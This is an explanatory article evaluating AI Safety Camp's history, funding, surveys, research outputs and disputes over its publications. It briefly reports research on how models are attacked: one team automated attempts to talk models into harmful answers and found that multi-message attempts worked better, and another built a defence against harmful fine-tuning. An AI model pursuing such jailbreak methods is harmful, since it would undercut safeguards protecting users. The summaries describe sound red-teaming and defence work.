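# What AI Safety Camp has produced: assessments of its projects and its alumni's careers

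## What is AI Safety Camp, and what would count as its impact?

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a non-profit program in which small teams work part-time and online for about three months, each on a project that aims to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. Most participants are students or early in their careers, and new to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The first edition, AISC1, met in April 2018. AISC11 began in January 2026, and the organisers are planning AISC12.

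The organisers hope that newcomers will go on to work in AI safety and that some projects will grow into something lasting. It is easier to count participants than to establish whether these things happen and whether they would have happened without the camp.

### From a shared house to remote teams

Linda Linsefors, a physicist by training, started the camp with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite others to try doing research together. She then met Remmelt Ellen, and they recruited a handful of other organisers. Ellen's *Proposal for the AI Safety Research Camp* (2018) described the aim as an "on-ramp" for future researchers. Participants would start on concrete research that could lead to papers, and the camp would make better use of the few experts able to train them. The first group met on Gran Canaria for ten days.

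Early camps began online and ended with participants staying together in person. For AISC2, held in Prague in October 2018, groups of three to five people studied together online for seven weeks and then worked side by side for ten days, aiming to produce a paper, a long blog post or a code repository. AISC3 met in a Spanish hotel. Ellen recalled in a comment on an AI Safety Camp fundraising page that the organisers quickly moved AISC4 online when COVID-19 struck. In late 2023 the organisers were still talking about bringing back an in-person version if they had the money, but AISC9, AISC10 and AISC11 all ran remotely.

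The organisers also handed much of the selection to research leads, now called "project leads". By AISC8, in 2023, projects had a lead who proposes the project, picks the team and works in it. Reviewing team applications had taken more of the organisers' time than any other task. Leads can usually tell whether an applicant suits a project that calls for particular skills, which the organisers often could not. The format also spares the camp from competing for senior mentors, who are scarce. MATS, a program often compared with the camp, relies on such mentors. It is also full-time and selective, and costs more to run.

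For the eleventh edition, for example, would-be leads submitted proposals by 28 September 2025. The organisers asked leads of research projects for some research experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier AI safety program (*Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*, 2025). Leads of projects to stop harmful AI development needed experience overseeing similar work, or a solid plan for recruiting someone who had it. The organisers promised at least one call to everyone who applied on time, and they judged the revised proposal rather than the first draft. According to the invitation's timetable, newcomers could apply to the accepted projects from 25 October, and leads had until 21 December to choose their teams. After an opening weekend on 10 and 11 January 2026, teams met weekly until 19 April, with final presentations planned for the following week.

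Leads commit at least ten hours a week. *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*, a third-party event listing by Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker, gives the same figure for team members. Over fourteen weeks that comes to about 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work. Charlie Steiner's *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022) puts the total for earlier teams at about a hundred hours. Most people fit this around a job or a degree. The camp has sometimes paid stipends ($1,500 for a lead and $1,000 for a team member at AISC10, though not to everyone), but it had no money for them when it called for AISC11 leads.

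The projects vary widely. One AISC11 team set out to simulate a market in permits for large AI training runs, and another to find out when "probes", simple classifiers that monitor a model for worrying behaviour, stop working. A third planned a YouTube channel of short videos on the loss of control over AI. Ellen coordinates the campaigning projects, which the organisers label "Stop/Pause AI". Robert Kralisch, who joined as an organiser for AISC10, handles the research projects. Linsefors left the organising team after AISC10.

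### How many people, and how much money

Over the first eight editions, the organisers counted 251 participants in 74 teams, an average of between three and four people per team. AISC9, in early 2024, was far larger than any earlier edition, with the organisers reporting 130 participants near its start and 159 at its end. Any success rate depends on which count is used, since the same number of later jobs gives a rate 22 percent higher with 130 participants than with 159. For AISC10, AI Safety Camp reported 405 applications for 32 projects, with applications up 65 percent and projects up 19 percent from the previous edition.

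The available figures for AISC11 cover projects, not people. AI Safety Camp told donors that Kralisch had evaluated 31 research proposals and accepted 19, and that the number of Stop/Pause projects had doubled to 10. That makes 29 projects, while the Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker lists 27 public ones. Kralisch rejected nearly two in five research proposals. At AISC9, which two organisers initially ran without pay, the rejection rate outside the campaigning projects was about one in five.

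Funding has determined the size of the staff more than the size of the camp. The EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* page puts total funding up to July 2022 at $600,000. The Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed, gave $290,000, Effective Altruism Funds gave $180,000 through its Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave $130,000. After FTX collapsed, the organisers froze $255,000 in case creditors claimed it back, and they have appealed to private donors for each edition since AISC10.

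AISC12 depends on such an appeal. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* (2026), Ellen asked for at least $20,000 and ideally $90,000 by 6 March 2026, with SFF matching each donation. A later version of the appeal listed $50,000 of the match as unclaimed, down from $90,000, so some donors had evidently responded. In June 2026 the edition was still a plan. AI Safety Camp estimated the edition's basic costs at up to $126,000 and promised to examine the assumptions behind each research proposal more rigorously.

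### Five terms and one invented participant

Ines is an invented web developer in Porto who joins an AISC10 team in January 2025. Her team tests a safety technique on a small language model, and in April it publishes the code and a blog post. The code and post are *outputs*, things that a project made. In October a research organisation hires her. The job is an *outcome*, a later change in a person's work or in the field. Organisers do not always separate the two. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025), their record of that edition, covers papers and community resources as well as follow-up grants and moves to full-time work, which are outcomes.

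An outcome that follows the camp may not be caused by it. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the camp, which nobody can observe. If Ines would otherwise have stayed in web development permanently, her move into AI safety is a *conversion*. If she would have taken an online course instead and found a similar job in October 2026, her move is an *acceleration*, because the camp brought her into the field a year earlier. If the research organisation had already offered her the job before January, the camp did not change her employment, though the practice may help her do the work better.

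The choice between these stories has a large effect on any estimate. Suppose Ines will work in AI safety for 20 years. A conversion is then worth 20 years of work to the field and the acceleration is worth one. Suppose also that she puts the chance of conversion at 10 percent, of a one-year acceleration at 60 percent and of no effect at 30 percent. The expected gain is

0.1 × 20 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.6 years,

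and 2 of those 2.6 years come from the one-in-ten chance that she would never have entered the field. An evaluator who moved that chance from 10 percent to 5, and added the difference to "no effect", would cut the estimate to 1.6 years. Few people know their own past well enough to tell 5 percent from 10. Even then the sum leaves out the person who would have taken the job if Ines had not.

Real cases are often hard to classify. Erik Leklem took part in AISC11 while moving out of a career in the US government. In a comment on the AI Safety Camp appeal, he wrote that the camp had been "a big part of further activating me" to make the change. His government work already included AI governance, and "further" suggests that he was moving in that direction before the camp. That sounds more like acceleration than conversion, but he did not say what he would have done without the camp.

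Before the first camp, the organisers set targets for its outputs and outcomes. They expected three of five groups to finish with initial results and a promising first draft. Within six months they hoped for three or more draft papers that the research community considered promising, and within a year for three or more participants with funding or a research role in AI safety or strategy. A camp could meet all of these targets by admitting people who would have succeeded without it.

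### Talent funnel and incubator

In its appeal for AISC11, AI Safety Camp described itself as "part incubator and part talent funnel". The organisers said that talented newcomers learn by working on a concrete project and then find work in the field, and they credited this funnel with 43 jobs. They also said that more experienced researchers find collaborators at the camp for work that continues after the edition ends, and for this incubator role they pointed to 10 organisations that alumni had founded. Both figures count only the outcomes the organisers know of.

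Testing the funnel claim requires knowing what share of participants were outside the field before the camp and in it a year or two later, and how similar people who did not attend fared. Rejected applicants are the obvious comparison group, and with 405 applications AISC10 probably had plenty of them. The comparison would tend to overstate the camp's effect, though, because leads pick the applicants who look most able, and those people were more likely to find jobs anyway. The effect may also have changed over time. The organisers concede that many programs now train newcomers, so someone the camp rejected in 2025 had more alternatives than someone it rejected in 2018.

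Counting jobs is also difficult because people disagree about which jobs help. The organisers include a position at OpenAI in their list of alumni jobs, but state on the same page that they consider positions there "net negative". A funder who thinks safety staff at the large AI companies do useful work would assess the same list differently.

The incubator claim depends on the few projects that outlast the camp. Linsefors (2025) wrote in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* that most projects end with the camp and only a few teams keep working together. Her favourite example is AI Standards Lab, which continues a project from AISC8. An average over all projects would therefore be a poor test of the claim. A better test is whether outside funders paid for the projects that continued, and what those projects achieved. It also matters whether the lead could have found a team elsewhere, because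 a lead arrives with an idea and some experience and might well have pursued the idea alone.

Papers and posts matter less to either claim than one might expect of a research program. Linsefors argued that three months of part-time work is short, especially for people who must first get to know each other, so the direct outputs should matter less than the lessons and connections. She offered this as her personal view, which other organisers might not share. It is a reasonable expectation given about 140 hours per participant. It also means that the case for the camp depends less on papers, which any outsider can read and judge, and more on careers and contacts, where an evaluator has to rely much more on what participants report about themselves.

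### Who has assessed the camp

Besides the organisers' own records, four sets of documents contain evidence about the camp's value. The LTFF published its reasons for grants in 2019 and 2021. Steiner interviewed participants and mentors in early 2022, and later that year Daniel Filan published a survey on resources for learning about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The organisers then commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy that they say started from conversations at the camp.

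| Year | Author | Who paid | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 onwards | The organisers | The camp | Lists of outputs, follow-up grants and alumni positions |
| 2019, 2021 | LTFF | The fund itself | Grantmakers' written reasons |
| 2022 | Steiner | Unknown | Interviews with a sample of participants and mentors |
| 2022 | Filan | Unknown | Survey on the usefulness of alignment resources |
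| 2024 | Arb Research | The organisers | Alumni surveys and interviews |

Arb published its assessment in January 2024, just as AISC9 was starting, so none of the outside assessments in the table could have measured the results of AISC9, AISC10 or AISC11. AISC9 alone had well over half as many participants as the first eight editions combined.

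## What do participants say about the camp in surveys and interviews?

Most participants say they enjoyed the camp and found it useful. The organisers collected feedback forms after nearly every edition, and in 2022 Filan and Steiner each asked people who knew the camp about it. None of them compared participants with similar people who had not attended.

### Feedback forms, from AISC1 to AISC9

The fullest record is a document with answers from 21 participants in an early camp. It does not number the edition, but it appears to be from AISC2, which had 27 participants, so 78 percent of them answered. The answers describe a ten-day retreat in Loutí, near Prague, where AISC2 met in October 2018, and the averages match those in AI Safety Camp's statistics for AISC2. AISC7 used the same venue in 2022, but its organisers sent out no survey form.

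Respondents were very happy with the camp. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how they felt about it, 16 of the 21 chose 5 and the rest chose 4. Sixteen also gave the top score for how likely they were to recommend a future camp. In the written answers that AI Safety Camp collected, one person said their best moment was proving a theorem, and another told future participants to expect "presentable, but not publishable results".

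Respondents rated the online preparation before the retreat lower, at an average of 3.33, and only one gave it a 5. Ten of the 21 found it not intense enough. The process for choosing research topics averaged 3.19, and respondents suggested regular check-ins, small compulsory deliverables and a clear research question before anyone picked a team. Several complained about teammates. One person's team had effectively lost half its members, and another respondent shared a room with someone who had abandoned their project. The later switch to project leads addresses some of these complaints. However, the camp now consists almost entirely of remote teamwork, which was the part of AISC2 that participants liked least.

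The organisers asked similar questions after other editions. They scored recommendations out of 5 until AISC3 and out of 10 from AISC4 onwards. The other ratings in the table use five-point scales.

| Edition | Forms / participants | Would recommend | Overall rating | Own productivity | Would ask someone outside the team for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 (2018) | 20 / 20 | – | 4.75 | – | – |
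| AISC2 (2018) | 21 / 27 | 4.71 of 5 | 4.76 | – | – |
| AISC3 (2019) | 25 / 28 | 4.58 of 5 | 4.46 | – | – |
| AISC4 (2020) | 19 / 24 | 8.44 of 10 | 3.83 | 3.33 | 3.28 |
| AISC5 (2021) | 19 / 22 | 8.21 of 10 | 4.16 | 3.32 | 3.00 |
| AISC6 (2022) | 19 / 45 | 8.68 of 10 | 4.16 | 3.53 | 2.74 |
| AISC8 (2023) | 34 / 65 | 7.56 of 10 | 3.88 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| AISC9 (2024) | 44 / 122 | 8.30 of 10 | 4.05 | 3.48 | 2.50 |

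One of the AISC5 forms came from an outside collaborator, and the participant counts for AISC8 and AISC9 leave out the leads. The AISC10 entry still contains AISC9's figures, next to a reminder to fill in the new ones, so it has no data on AISC10.

The overall rating fell when the camp went online at AISC4, but that was also the first pandemic edition, and the organisers changed the question from how participants felt about the camp to how satisfied they were with it. The rating has stayed close to 4 since then. Participants have been less satisfied with their own productivity, rating it around 3.3 to 3.5 in every edition where the organisers asked about it.

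The survey response rate has changed more than the ratings, falling from 86 percent for the first five editions (104 forms for 121 participants) to 42 percent for AISC6, AISC8 and AISC9 combined (97 forms for 232 participants). For AISC9 alone, the rate is 36 percent of team members. In *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, the organisers counted 159 participants, which would put the rate at 28 percent.

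This matters because people who drift away from a project probably like the camp less and are also less likely to fill in a form about it. Five AISC9 projects ended in cancellation during the camp or soon after. Suppose that the 78 AISC9 team members who did not answer would have given an average recommendation of 6 out of 10. The true average would then be

(44 × 8.30 + 78 × 6) / 122 ≈ 6.8,

well below the 8.3 on record. At AISC2 only six people were missing. If they had all given 3 out of 5, the average would have dropped from 4.71 to 4.33. The 6 is an assumption, and nobody knows what the missing people thought, but the early ratings are much safer from this problem than the recent ones.

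### Comparison with books, podcasts and courses

*Takeaways from a survey on AI alignment resources* (Daniel Filan, 2022) reports ratings of the camp and 23 other resources on the same scale, which helps show whether participants who rate the camp highly just rate everything in AI safety highly. Filan ran the survey in June and July 2022, originally to find out how useful people found his own podcast, AXRP. Respondents ticked each resource they had engaged with for more than 30 minutes and rated its usefulness from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Filan received 139 entries with demographic information but could use the ratings in only 99, because the data became corrupted whenever someone went back and changed an answer.

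The camp had the highest average, 3.4, with a standard error of 0.2. Conversations with alignment researchers came next at 3.1, followed by AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, at 3.0. Among people paid to do technical alignment research, the camp scored 3.7 and the runner-up, a newsletter, scored 3.2. Among people trying to enter the field, the camp tied for first with a machine learning bootcamp. Among those who already spent time on alignment problems, it scored the same as conversations with researchers.

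Filan did not report how many people rated the camp, but his other figures imply a maximum. He also ranked resources by total usefulness, which is the average rating multiplied by the number of raters. The camp's total was at most 85 and its average rating was 3.4, so at most 25 people rated it. Among paid researchers, its total was at most 19 and its average was 3.7, so the survey's most favorable result comes from at most five people. AISC1 to AISC6 had 166 participants, including some who came twice, so the survey reached at most about one in six of them.

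The survey also missed anyone who had tried the camp and then lost interest in alignment, since such people were unlikely to answer a questionnaire about alignment resources. In a later comment, Filan himself warned about bias in who took the survey and about vague questions. He added that when a few people use a resource and like it, this does not show whether those who chose not to use it would like it too.

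The ratings also did not account for time. The camp took about a hundred hours and a podcast episode takes one or two, so the camp should be more useful per person. When Filan asked paid researchers what they would recommend to newcomers, the camp came fifth with a score of 3.0, which corresponds to a 60 to 80 percent chance of recommending it. The introductory course, Rob Miles's videos, a book and a podcast scored higher. Few people would tell a complete beginner to start with a three-month project, so this ranking is not a criticism of the camp. It does show that whether the camp was the most useful option for those who did it is a separate question from whether it is the best next step for a newcomer.

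### What participants gained

Steiner's interviews give more detail about how participants found the camp useful. He did not say how many people he interviewed or how he chose them. He is an independent alignment researcher with a physics PhD, and he acknowledged that he was not an expert on how people enter the field.

The participants he met were knowledgeable and often had good machine learning skills. Most had been thinking about alignment for a year or more but lacked research experience. He concluded that the camp did not need to teach beginners. Many of them were probably heading towards AI safety anyway, so the camp had less chance to change their career plans. The first camp looked similar. A month after it ended, Linsefors reported that at least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety and that eight more felt more motivated or confident about research.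 Many of the others were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before they arrived.

Before the interviews, Steiner attributed 35 percent of the camp's value to signalling, meaning that participants could show employers and collaborators what they could do. He gave 25 percent to the research itself and 15 percent to learning. Afterwards he gave 35 percent to testing fit, 30 percent to signalling and 15 percent to research. These figures are one person's impressions, not a tally of answers. Everyone he asked acknowledged that the camp was short and that they had not been as ambitious as they could have been. They wanted to make something they were proud of, and they often learned more about themselves than about AI. Some found out that alignment research was not for them, which Steiner counted as a success, though it would not show up in a list of alumni jobs.

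Steiner was less impressed with the mentoring. Most mentors understandably did not put in many hours, so their teams made their own decisions and used them as occasional advisers and proofreaders. On the camp's own forms, which support his view, participants rated mentoring and feedback at 3.72 after AISC4 and 3.58 after AISC5. The rating rose to 4.11 at AISC6, where the mentors chose the topics, but fewer than half of the participants answered, and Steiner had interviewed nobody from that edition. He also thought that a short, fixed schedule suited engineering projects better than conceptual work, which tends to involve more false starts.

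Ellen replied under Steiner's post that the new percentages matched his own impressions of AISC1 to AISC5, but that contacts had also mattered a great deal to some alumni's careers and were hard to separate from signalling and testing fit. At AISC6, he wrote, about three mentors were slightly negative about the experience and three were somewhat to very positive. He added that an average can hide rare but extreme results. A camp might start a neglected line of research or, in his hypothetical example, hold a party at which someone crosses another person's boundaries. Ellen invited others to write the case against the camp's design. He was glad that Steiner had reached his conclusions without first talking to the organisers, who might have influenced them. Linsefors came across the post later and also agreed with it. The organisers had a stake in the answer, so their agreement is not independent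 confirmation.

Ellen mentioned contacts, but judging by the forms, participants in recent editions probably make most of theirs within their own team. From AISC4 to AISC9, participants' average rating of how likely they were to ask a teammate for help never fell below 4. The average for asking participants outside their team fell from 3.28 to 2.50 as the camp grew from 24 people to well over a hundred.

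### Testimonials and regrets

The warmest accounts of the camp are anecdotes on fundraising pages, not survey results. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was passing on what he had heard from others when he called the camp "the gold standard for this type of thing". Mowshowitz also quoted Ariel Gil of AI Standards Lab, who guessed that full-time work in the field would have come at least a year later without the camp. Other alumni added their stories in the comments. An appeal for money tends to attract people who want the camp to continue, and the organisers chose which quotations to put at the top.

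Tristan Williams, who had led a project, said that two members of his team had since shifted their focus to AI safety, but added that he had "no idea what the counterfactual impact is". Chris Leong, who took part in AISC4 and later returned as a lead, said that weekly meetings had made him work on days when he would otherwise have put it off. He also thought that the organisers should filter projects more strictly, because newcomers cannot be expected to judge which ones matter. Linsefors replied that the organisers already required every project to have a plausible account of its impact.

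Few clear regrets are on record. While the organisers were raising money around the time of AISC9, Linsefors mentioned one participant from the "last AISC", without specifying the edition, who regretted joining and thought they could have learned more by doing other things. She said she took the feedback seriously, but that she regularly met alumni who told her how useful the camp had been. Those alumni are also a biased sample, since the ones who stay in touch with an organiser are likely to be the satisfied ones.

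AI Safety Camp also has notes on more advanced participants, such as people who had published with a researcher at an AI safety organisation. Those at AISC3 gave mixed responses, and an experienced researcher and organiser concluded that the edition was "on the edge of fundable". The organisers think it was probably their least well-organised camp. Of four advanced participants at AISC4, two guessed that the camp had been a better use of their time than the alternatives, and the notes describe the other two as unclear. Four people are too few to generalise from, but asking participants to compare the camp with the alternatives is better than asking whether they would recommend it to a friend.

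### Why a good experience need not change a career

The AISC2 form had questions about food, accommodation, teammates and the research sprint, but none about whether the camp had changed anyone's plans. Even a direct question would have come too early. Participants in AISC1 filled in their forms on the day they left, after ten days of living and working together, when spirits were high and nobody had yet applied for a job. People may also soften their criticism when the organisers will read it. In a group of 27, an organiser could often guess who had written what, and at least one AISC2 respondent seems to have given a name.

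Ines, the invented web developer, could honestly give AISC10 nine out of ten whether it persuaded her to move into AI safety, brought her into the field a year early or made no difference to her job. A participant who hated their project and gave up on a research career might give it three, even if the camp had saved them from two wasted years. High ratings do make it less likely that the camp routinely put capable people off AI safety or left them with nothing to show for their time, since more of them would presumably have complained, at least in the early editions, when nearly everyone answered.

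To learn more, someone would have to ask the same people again a year or two later, including those who had left the field. The organisers do not appear to have published such a follow-up themselves. Linsefors said that they had too few staff to do one properly, and that they hired Arb, which surveyed alumni, largely to test their own beliefs about the camp.

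## What research and other work came out of the projects?

The first nine editions produced at least 77 papers, posts and pieces of software. About two thirds of these are posts, mostly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers discuss their work. The organisers keep a public spreadsheet of outputs and ask people to add anything missing.

### What the spreadsheet contains

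The figure of 77 leaves out seven of the spreadsheet's 84 entries. One repeats a paper from AISC9. Five are placeholders for AISC9 projects that had no output to list yet, with notes such as "drafting". The seventh is a video Rob Miles made about an AISC5 team's results. Every other entry counts as one output, even where a team published the same study as both a post and a paper.

| Edition | Papers | Posts | Software | Total |
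|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AISC2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| AISC3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| AISC4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| AISC5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| AISC6 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 17 |
| AISC7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| AISC8 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 14 |
| AISC9 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 14 | 52 | 11 | 77 |

The entries differ a lot in size. Some posts are whole series, and one AISC9 entry covers separate work by eight team members. The 14 papers include two that were still drafts and two that were under review as of the last edits to their entries.

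The edition numbers are not always reliable either. One team, which studied how an AI system should balance several objectives, is listed under AISC5, AISC6 and AISC7 in consecutive rows. It seems more likely that spreadsheet autofill increased the number in each row than that the team came back twice, so the only paper listed under AISC7 probably belongs to AISC5.

The spreadsheet is missing many projects. Linsefors counted 14 teams at AISC8, and the spreadsheet has entries for 10 of them. For AISC9, it has finished work from 11 of 26 projects. Some of the others had shut down, but a gap may also mean that nobody filled in the entry. Some teams also held work back. An AISC4 team that ran a survey on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe shared its full results privately because it worried about bad publicity. The spreadsheet stops at AISC9, and its latest clearly dated paper went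 online in May 2024.

### Three examples

The first camp's most prominent result is *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, a mathematical paper about AI systems that learn by trial and error in a world where others can predict what they will do. James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse began it at AISC1 in 2018, and NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted it for a spotlight presentation in 2021.

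The classic example is Newcomb's problem. A player may take either a closed box alone or the closed box and an open one. The open box holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that a learning system takes only the closed box with probability p, and that the predictor knows this and fills the box with the same probability. The average payoffs are then

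closed box only: 1,000,000 × p

both boxes: 1,000,000 × p + 1,000

Taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better, so a system that learns the value of each action from experience will do it more and more often. As p falls towards zero, so does the chance of finding the million, and the system ends up with about $1,000 a round when it could have had $1,000,000. The team proved more generally that such a system can only settle on a policy if every action it takes is the best one available, given that others expect it to follow that policy. The system therefore cannot settle on some policies that might earn far more, and in some environments it never settles on any policy.

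*Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs* (2024), by Domenic Rosati and nine co-authors, came out of AISC9. Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who can download a model can undo much of that with a little extra training on harmful examples. Rosati's team tried to make this harder by training a model so that its internal patterns for harmful text looked like random noise, while keeping its ability to handle harmless text.

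The team then attacked the model with harmful training data. The defended model was much harder to corrupt than an ordinary one, and it could still learn harmless new tasks. The defence also worked against some kinds of harm that the team had left out of the defensive training, if they resembled the kinds it had included. An attacker with more data or more aggressive training settings could still corrupt the model. The paper went online in May 2024, and NeurIPS accepted it later that year.

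The third example, AI Standards Lab, came out of an AISC8 project on AI policy and has no entry in the spreadsheet. Technical standards are documents in which experts agree on how to test a product or manage its risks, and companies often follow them to show that they comply with a law. A few paragraphs in the right standard could affect many developers. But the committees that issue standards don't usually record who drafted which paragraph, so even successful work on standards would be hard to find in a list of papers and posts.

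### How much of the work belongs to the camp?

According to comments in the spreadsheet, the camp contributed little to some of the listed work. Justin Shovelain estimated that only about a quarter of the work on one AISC1 post was done as part of the camp. Jan Kulveit's post on human values and motivations is listed under AISC2, with a comment that the camp probably contributed little to it because he was busy with other things during the retreat. Kulveit himself gave the camp a bit more credit, writing that part of the post came from his team's work there.

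Adam Shimi's AISC4 team wrote a series of posts on goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Shimi was already working on this before he applied, and Ellen thinks he would probably have written about as much without the camp. The camp may still have helped him find collaborators, since three of the four team members continued working together and published a second series.

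Shovelain estimated how much of the work was done at the camp, while Ellen guessed at what would have happened without it. A project lead might have written a post anyway even if the team wrote all of it during the camp, and the camp might have been essential to a post even if only a quarter of the work happened there. The total of 77 adjusts for neither the share of work done at the camp nor what would have happened without it, and the comments cover too few entries to correct it.

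Some of the work was shared with other programs. At AISC9, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea led a project on whether AI systems could do alignment research, which produced three reviews of existing research. The spreadsheet names 15 people besides him, of whom eight came from the camp, four from the SPAR program and three from another program, MARS. If each program counted all three reviews, together they would report nine outputs.

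The duplicate entry for the paper by Rosati's team shows how loosely the organisers track credit. One version lists seven people and the other six, and only five names appear in both.

### AISC10 and AISC11

In the post *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, the organisers list results for 27 of AISC10's 32 projects but do not explain what happened to the other five. For 25 of the 27, the outputs include a short talk at an event called MAISU. At least four projects also produced a paper.

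For one of these papers, Sohaib Imran's team studied whether language models change their "beliefs" sensibly when they see new evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the correct size of such a change, and the team devised a score for how closely a model follows it. They tested several models from five families and found that larger and more capable models followed it more closely. Another team found that GPT-2, an early language model, relies heavily on punctuation marks in several of its layers. A more recent model from DeepSeek did so in only one layer, and Google's Gemma did so in none. That team had submitted its paper to a conference and was awaiting a decision.

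The third paper surveys representation engineering, a family of methods for finding and editing concepts such as honesty inside a model. The fourth is *Understanding Trust*, by the researcher Abram Demski. He gave participants weekly lectures on his research and met each of them individually. They helped him revise the paper, which describes his approach, and two of them became co-authors. The project is a good example of the camp working as training, but crediting the whole paper to the camp would be misleading because Demski brought the ideas with him.

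Other teams had interesting results without listing a paper. Egg Syntax's team invented small worlds with randomly chosen scientific laws and asked language models to work out the laws. The leading models of early 2025 could do this, but not reliably. Diogo Cruz's team automated attempts to talk models into harmful answers and found that spreading an attempt over several messages worked better than using a single one, even against the best models they tried. A team that set out to automate safety research contributed a template to the public code of the AI Scientist, the company Sakana's research system. Sakana's acceptance of the template is modest evidence, which most of the entries lack, that someone outside the camp found the work useful.

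The number of outputs is a poor measure of the effort behind a project. Twenty-three people worked on a project about how models handle numerical data over time, and they published an intermediate report and two interactive tools. Two people ran a campaign against AI companies in San Francisco. They handed out flyers several days a week for three months and said they had talked to thousands of people, but the post lists no output for them. The campaign's effect would depend on what the people they talked to did afterwards, and the organisers give no evidence about that.

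AISC11 ended in April 2026 and appears to have no similar list yet, but one project, on the assumptions behind arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe, has begun publishing. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, 2026) is the first in its series of posts. Sean Herrington, who led the project and was the post's main author, had been a team member at AISC10 a year earlier.

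For most other AISC11 projects, only the plans are available. For example, according to AI Safety Camp, one team that wanted to simulate a market in permits for large training runs promised reusable code, a short working paper and a checklist for regulators. Plans are not evidence of results, and AISC9's five placeholders show that some teams take longer than they expect and may never finish.

### The dispute over papers

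In January 2024, the organisers warned that AISC9 might be the last edition unless they found more money. In the discussion that followed, the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa noted that all but two of the papers on the camp's fundraising page were from 2021 or earlier. One of the two was in what he called a second-tier journal, and the other was at a NeurIPS workshop, which is easier to get into than the main conference. He counted 52 participants in the previous edition and thought the rate of publication was poor, since AISC7 and AISC8 had both had time to publish.

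A former participant, who had donated €5,000 to the camp, replied that the page listed only eight papers, and that six in the four years from 2018 to 2021 and two in the next two years would not be much of a decline. The donor also doubted that paper counts reflected the program's quality, because people had praised the early camps even though those camps published little.

Kwa's count was also too low. The spreadsheet lists four papers that came out between 2022 and his comment. One is the goal misgeneralization paper, which an AISC5 team wrote and which appeared at ICML, another top conference, in 2022. It first went online in 2021, which may be why he did not count it as recent. His criticism of the latest editions holds up better. Only one finished paper in the spreadsheet clearly came from AISC7 or AISC8. It studies how language-model-style networks solve mazes and went online in December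 2023.

The organisers objected to judging the camp by its papers. Ellen replied that the camp exists to train newcomers. He wrote that the organisers had never aimed for papers at selective conferences, and that "some came out anyway". He also thought that most of the groundbreaking research in AI safety had first appeared outside peer-reviewed journals, and he suggested including posts in any count. Linsefors added that the list covered only work done directly through the camp, while many alumni had published a lot since. Kwa agreed that alumni's later research would be a better measure, but said he did not have time to collect it. He still valued conferences because reviewers check that work is new and clearly explained, and newcomers meet experienced researchers there.

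A part-time program for beginners can succeed without publishing much. But the organizers had shown donors a list of papers, so it was fair of Kwa to ask how good they were. If the papers are a side effect of training, they should not count for much in the camp's favor either.

Ellen did propose one use for them. He would be concerned if the number of papers, grants and jobs fell in later editions relative to the camp's size. For papers, the spreadsheet allows a rough check:

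AISC1 to AISC5: 5 papers for 121 participants, or 4.1 per 100

AISC6 to AISC8: 4 papers for 130 participants, or 3.1 per 100

AISC9: 5 papers for 159 participants, or 3.1 per 100

This looks like a small decline, but if the one paper under AISC7 belongs to AISC5, the first figure rises to 5.0 and the second falls to 2.3, a decline of more than half. The result depends too much on one paper to support either side.

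Publication lag makes recent editions look even worse. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* took more than two and a half years to appear and another year to reach NeurIPS, so anyone judging AISC1 by its papers in early 2020 would have missed it. Some papers appear sooner. Rosati's team put its first paper online in February 2024, while AISC9 was still running. But Kwa was writing less than a year after AISC8 ended. More than two years have passed since then and the spreadsheet is out of date, so a fair count today would have to start with the participants' own publication lists.

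Ellen had asked critics to read some of the camp's research, and Kwa said he could judge an AISC8 post on soft optimization because it cited his own work. Soft optimization means making a system pursue its goal only to a limited degree, in case the goal is slightly wrong. Kwa thought the post was somewhat weaker than one of his own, which had taken him nine person-weeks and which he considered not quite good enough to publish. He estimated that the camp team had spent 24 person-weeks on theirs, plus some time from their lead, Jeremy Gillen.

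A team member called this a significant overestimate and guessed 12 to 15. The gap comes almost entirely from the hours per week. Kwa assumed four people working half-time for 12 weeks:

4 × 0.5 × 12 = 24 person-weeks.

The team member recalled working about ten hours a week, a quarter of a full-time job. At that rate, four people would have spent 12 person-weeks and five would have spent 15. Linsefors named five participants besides Gillen, so the lower range is more plausible, as long as the others worked similar hours. Even the lower range is more than Kwa's nine person-weeks. The team member said that they were beginners who had spent much of the time learning the subject, and thought they had done fine.

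Some of that learning carried over into later projects. Benjamin Kolb, one of the five, joined an AISC9 project on AI systems that do not maximise their goals, and then led a soft optimization project at AISC10. His AISC10 team tested quantilization, in which a system picks at random from the better-scoring actions that a trusted policy might take, instead of always choosing the action with the highest score. In both of the team's experiments, quantilization did better than a standard method that penalises a system for straying too far from the trusted policy. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* lists only a short talk for the project.

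## How did the goal misgeneralization paper begin at the camp?

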